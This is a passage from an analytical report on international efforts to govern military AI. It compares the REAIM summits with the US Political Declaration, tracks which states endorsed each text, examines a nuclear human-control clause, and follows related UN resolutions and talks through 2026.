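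The United States endorsed the Blueprint under the Biden administration and opted out of Pathways under the next administration. Waldersee's report contains no official American explanation. Delegates said some countries were hesitant to sign joint agreements because of tension between the United States and its European allies and uncertainty about the future of the relationship. RSIS linked this tension to fears that the United States might annex Greenland and to older disputes over Ukraine and technology regulation. The refusal also fits the administration's wider dislike of international rules for military AI, shown in a UN vote in late 2025.

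Russia had no chance to endorse the first two texts, because the organisers excluded it from the summits in The Hague and Seoul. None of the three largest nuclear powers has endorsed Pathways. Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa endorsed neither the Call nor Pathways.

According to the Dutch and Spanish lists, 33 states endorsed both the first and third texts. Another 24 endorsed the first but not the third, and only two of these are great powers. Twelve endorsed the third but not the first, including Austria, Ireland, Kenya, Pakistan and Ukraine.

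Transatlantic tension could explain some of the departures. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which depend heavily on American protection against Russia, are all missing from the Spanish list. But Finland, Norway and Romania are in a similar position and did endorse. Most of the 24 absent countries are outside Europe, and they include seven of the eight Arab endorsers of 2023, all except Morocco. A dispute over Greenland is unlikely to explain why Kuwait or Tunisia stayed away.

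Some of these states may never have been firm supporters, since the Dutch organisers counted participants as endorsers unless they objected. Others dropped out before 2026. Malaysia was on the Dutch list, but RSIS found that Singapore, Brunei and the Philippines were the only Southeast Asian states that had endorsed the Blueprint.

The content of Pathways probably put off other governments. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN's disarmament research institute who advised on the process, told Waldersee that some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Her colleague Giacomo Persi Paoli had warned in Seoul that "going too fast, too soon" might drive many countries away. Brekelmans described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but fear that their adversaries will not observe them. Yet the Blueprint was more concrete than the Call and gained slightly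 more support, so detail alone does not explain the fall. RSIS adds that the third summit slipped from late 2025 to February 2026 and that governments lost momentum in the meantime.

### Doubts about a fourth summit

The A Coruña summit ended with no word on whether there would be another. In February 2026, Harjani and Liu asked whether governments wanted one, who would host it, and what it would be for after three outcome texts. They were more worried about the smaller number of endorsers than about the absence of China and the United States. That absence did not make the summits irrelevant, in their view, because middle powers had started them and could keep them going.

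Kenya announced in Geneva on 19 June 2026 that it would host the fourth summit in Nairobi. *Kenya to Host Global Military AI Summit in 2027* (2026), from Kenya's Ministry of Defence, gave the dates as 7 and 8 April 2027. By October, when the ministry published *Kenya Champions Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Shape Global Security*, it had moved the summit to 14 and 15 April.

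Kenya is an experienced choice, having co-hosted the Seoul summit and held African consultations in 2024 and 2025, the second with representatives of 17 countries. It will also be the first African host, which could ease the complaint, common since the Hague summit, that Western governments dominate the process.

The purpose of the summits is still unsettled. In *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit*, Harjani (2026) writes that Kenya must show what the summits offer that newer UN discussions do not. Harjani argues that they suit technical subjects that are a poor fit for the General Assembly, such as testing methods and the effect of AI on military decisions. Kenya should therefore, in Harjani's view, put less effort into another text. It could set up working groups to write guidelines on specific issues, an idea taken from the Political Declaration, or create a permanent forum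 with companies. It could also use the regional consultations to train officials.

This seems sensible, since Pathways already contains more recommendations than most defence ministries are likely to carry out by April. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, has said the summit will focus on putting commitments into practice, including by strengthening institutions and training staff. Neither of the Kenyan ministry's announcements mentions a fourth text.

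## Did the two tracks support or compete with each other?

Harjani treated the two tracks as parts of one effort when he proposed that the Nairobi summit borrow the idea of working groups from the Political Declaration. But some thought the Declaration's association with the United States kept states away, and others complain that too many separate initiatives cover the same ground. The evidence from 2023 and 2024 mostly supports Harjani's view, since several governments were leading members of both tracks and at least one idea seems to have passed between them. It is less clear that this cooperation helped either track much.

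### Who joined both tracks

At the end of 2024 the Declaration had 58 endorsers and the Blueprint for Action had 61. The leading governments on the two lists were largely the same. Wang lists the Netherlands and South Korea, which started the summits, along with Britain and Singapore, among the states that had joined the Declaration by mid-November 2023. So at least four of the five governments that organised the Seoul summit had already endorsed the American text. The United States endorsed the summit texts in both The Hague and Seoul.

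Other states joined only one track, at least for a time. China endorsed the Call to Action but not the Declaration. Austria joined the Declaration without having endorsed the Call, chaired one of the Declaration's working groups, and then endorsed Pathways to Action in 2026. These examples show that a government could join both tracks, but not exactly how many did.

Israel and Ukraine were missing from the first list of Declaration endorsers. DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* attributed their absence to their use of AI in their wars. That may be right about Israel, which has also stayed out of the summit texts. But Ukraine endorsed Pathways while still at war, so using AI in combat evidently does not stop a government from supporting voluntary rules.

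A large overlap in membership would ease fears of a split, but it would also limit what the Declaration could add. If most of its members would have come to the summits anyway, the Declaration gave them extra meetings and a more detailed text but brought few new governments into the discussion. The overlap also meant that a change of policy in Washington could hurt both tracks at once.

### One clause on nuclear weapons

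The February 2023 draft of the Declaration said that states should keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" means the clause would also require human involvement when a program detects incoming missiles, because a president with a few minutes to respond may have little else to go on.

The United States, Britain and France had made the promise before the Declaration, in almost the same words, in a 2022 working paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

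The final *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* has no such clause, because some states had read it as legitimising nuclear weapons. A rule about how to decide responsibly on nuclear use seems to imply that such a decision could be responsible.

Ten months later, clause 5 of the Blueprint restored the American wording almost unchanged. It also addressed the earlier objection by adding that the commitment was without prejudice to the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons. In Seoul, 61 governments endorsed a sentence that the United States had removed from its own text while looking for support. This is the best evidence that the tracks helped each other, though the sentence may have come from Britain, a co-host that had made the same promise in 2022, rather than from the Declaration.

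Two months after the Seoul summit, Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the Blueprint's clause on this point probably does not explain why China refused to endorse it.

Attempts to turn the sentence into a stronger commitment met much more resistance. In September 2025 Dick Schoof, then the Dutch prime minister, presented the Global Commission's guidelines at the UN and urged states to sign a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons (WORLD, *Netherlands asks UN members to ban AI-controlled nukes*, 2025). Pathways did not include the proposal.

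That winter the General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for a separate resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems until all nuclear weapons are eliminated. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea.

The United States, Britain and France seem willing to make this promise only voluntarily, which would explain why their votes look inconsistent with what they said in 2022. They offered the promise then as a description of their own policy, whereas here other states were demanding it and linking it to disarmament. An idea can therefore pass fairly easily between voluntary texts and still have little chance of becoming an obligation.

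### Shared work or scattered effort

Hoekstra had treated the two tracks as complementary in The Hague, when he welcomed the American text as a response to the Call to Action. On this view, the summits would bring in China, companies and academics and decide which problems mattered, while the Declaration's members worked out how to address them in their own armed forces. CNAS was optimistic about the Declaration's role in March 2024, when it called it "a blueprint for a growing consensus". The endorsing states set up working groups the same month, which fitted this view well.

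Critics had several reasons to think the two tracks competed or wasted effort. Stop Killer Robots had objected to the United States releasing its own document at another government's summit, at the same time as the summit's text. Any ministry that wanted to support both had to study two texts and clear two endorsements with its lawyers. DailyAI suspected that China and Russia rejected the Declaration because the United States had written it, regardless of what they thought of its substance.

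In Just Security, Vestner and Cleobury warn of "a scattering of efforts" and a loss of momentum. Their warning covers the autonomous weapons talks and the General Assembly debates as well as the two voluntary texts. They also point to fatigue among diplomats, who have recently had to staff UN working groups on biological weapons, cyber operations and outer space.

The point about the American label is partly right. China had endorsed the Call, a Dutch and South Korean initiative on the same subject, nine months before the first governments joined the Declaration, so the subject itself cannot have been the obstacle. But China later also declined the Blueprint, which South Korea had led. The label explains even less about Russia, which has voted against resolutions on military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea wrote.

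The two tracks divided the work until the Declaration's process stopped. REAIM then began to address the same subjects as the Declaration. Several steps in Pathways, such as audit trails and testing tied to defined uses, closely resemble some of the Declaration's ten measures. The Declaration may have influenced Pathways, since many governments knew both texts. But these ideas are standard in military AI policy, so the similarity is weak evidence of influence.

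The REAIM summits gained a few endorsers while the Declaration was growing and lost many more after the Declaration was suspended. This is the opposite of what one would expect if the Declaration had been drawing support away from REAIM.

This is weak evidence against rivalry, because too much else changed at the same time. The new administration in Washington became less supportive of both tracks, the third summit was delayed by several months, and the A Coruña text was more specific than its predecessors. Counting endorsements would also not show whether the tracks competed for officials' time.

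### The Netherlands and South Korea turn to the UN

The two founders of REAIM, the Netherlands and South Korea, also raised military AI at the UN. In October 2024, a month after the Seoul summit, Dutch diplomats told the First Committee in the Government of the Netherlands' *UNGA 1C* statement that it was "also time to bring discussions about AI in the military domain to the UN". They proposed a resolution on the subject with South Korea.

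The committee approved the draft resolution by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. Russia and North Korea voted against it. The text warned of several dangers that the Blueprint had listed shortly before, such as an arms race. An idea from a summit that states joined voluntarily had reached a body in which every UN member has a vote.

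The General Assembly adopted the text as resolution 79/239, which asked the Secretary-General to collect views from governments and others and to write a report. The report appeared in June 2025, and the Dutch then proposed a three-day informal exchange to discuss it, as set out in the Government of the Netherlands' *UNGA 1C80* statement. HCSS, the think tank that served as the Global Commission's secretariat, hoped that the new resolution would be a step towards the "gradual institutionalisation of norms", meaning that a subject that had depended on governments offering to host summits would become regular UN business.

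The Assembly adopted the second resolution, 80/58, in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5. The United States had voted for the 2024 resolution but voted against this one, along with Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reported.

The resolution therefore lost very few votes because of American opposition, while support for REAIM fell by about a quarter when the United States stayed out in A Coruña. If governments had abandoned REAIM mainly to please Washington, more of them would probably have changed their votes at the UN too. The comparison is rough, though, because voting to hold a discussion commits a government to much less than endorsing 28 paragraphs that include advice on its own procurement and training.

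### Three days in Geneva

The exchange, the first UN meeting of its kind on military AI, took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. The United States did not attend. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes a discussion that went well beyond autonomous weapons. Participants heard about systems including Maven, which American forces had used earlier that year to help identify targets in Iran. Many speakers worried that such tools speed up combat decisions so much that little time remains for informed human judgment.

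Proposals for next steps ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed anything binding, and the participants agreed on little beyond continuing the talks.

*Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*, by Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, three human rights lawyers and advocates who followed the meeting, also reports that most of the big technology companies that supply armed forces took no active part. The thirteen official sessions included little discussion of them. Bringing companies and governments together is the main thing the REAIM summits offer that the UN does not. A ministry that buys a commercial model and wants to know how the supplier tested it would probably have learned more at the Seoul summit than at the Geneva meeting.

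Joris and colleagues also argue that talk of "responsible" and "ethical" use can make governments lose sight of human rights law, which already binds them. This objection applies to both voluntary tracks. For example, a government that builds a target list from biometric records needs a legal basis for collecting those records, whichever declaration it has endorsed. The Declaration and the REAIM texts do say that states must obey international law, but they concentrate on how armed forces build and use their systems, so the criticism has some force.

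Most states in Geneva wanted a new UN process, and many favoured an open-ended working group, a negotiating or advisory body that any member state can join. According to Just Security, timing was a problem for the sponsors because the First Committee would meet in October, but the Convention that hosts the autonomous weapons talks would not decide their future until November. A new process created in October might duplicate those talks, but waiting for the November decision would delay the new process by a year.

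On 30 October 2026 the First Committee approved a third Dutch and South Korean resolution with 171 votes in favour, six more than the first received. Nguyen (2026), in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, reports that it provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use of AI. This sounds more regular than the three days in Geneva, and perhaps less formal than the working group many states had requested. If so, it was a sensible way to avoid prejudging the November conference, where the parties extended the weapons talks.

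The UN process has not replaced the summits, since the Netherlands and South Korea are pursuing both. Vestner and Cleobury see some tension in sponsoring one process that is open to every state and another that has excluded Russia. They expect the sponsors to answer that the summits complement a UN process by bringing in other kinds of participants. That answer is fairly convincing, because few companies were present in Geneva.

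### What the largest powers want instead

At the Geneva exchange, Russia called REAIM "destructive" and described it as an attempt by a narrow group of countries to impose ready-made solutions on everyone else. The complaint has some basis, since the organisers had left Russia out of the first two summits. But exclusion cannot be Russia's only objection, because it also opposed the military AI resolutions of 2024 and 2025 at the UN, where it had a vote.

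Russia said it would accept a consensus-based dialogue that included all the major powers, and it proposed holding it in the UN Disarmament Commission. Vestner and Cleobury call the suggestion perhaps mischievous. The United States had objected that year to putting emerging technologies on the Commission's agenda, so the Commission could meet only informally.

They also suggest that a consensus rule might make both Russia and the United States more willing to join a new UN process. It might, but it would also bring back the veto that had held up the autonomous weapons talks and helped persuade the Dutch to try a different approach.

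China has been more consistent in preferring the UN as a forum than in its positions on the texts. It preferred the UN in 2023, and has since voted for resolution 80/58, attended the Geneva exchange and supported a new UN process. It also uses the General Assembly for purposes of its own that no REAIM text serves. On 4 December 2026, Beijing time, the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on the peaceful use of technology for the fourth time. *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向* (万 and 曹, 2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman linked the resolution to AI and to the removal of undue restrictions, and condemned the abuse of export controls.

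The United States has become the hardest of the three to bring into any shared process. Vestner and Cleobury think the current administration would almost certainly stay out of UN talks on military AI, although they note that it has not rejected REAIM in the same way.

The United States has been willing to talk to China directly. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Voice of America, November 2026). No written statement released after the talks mentioned that agreement. If Bessent's account is right, the two governments accept a principle much like the one in paragraph 12 of Pathways, which neither has endorsed.
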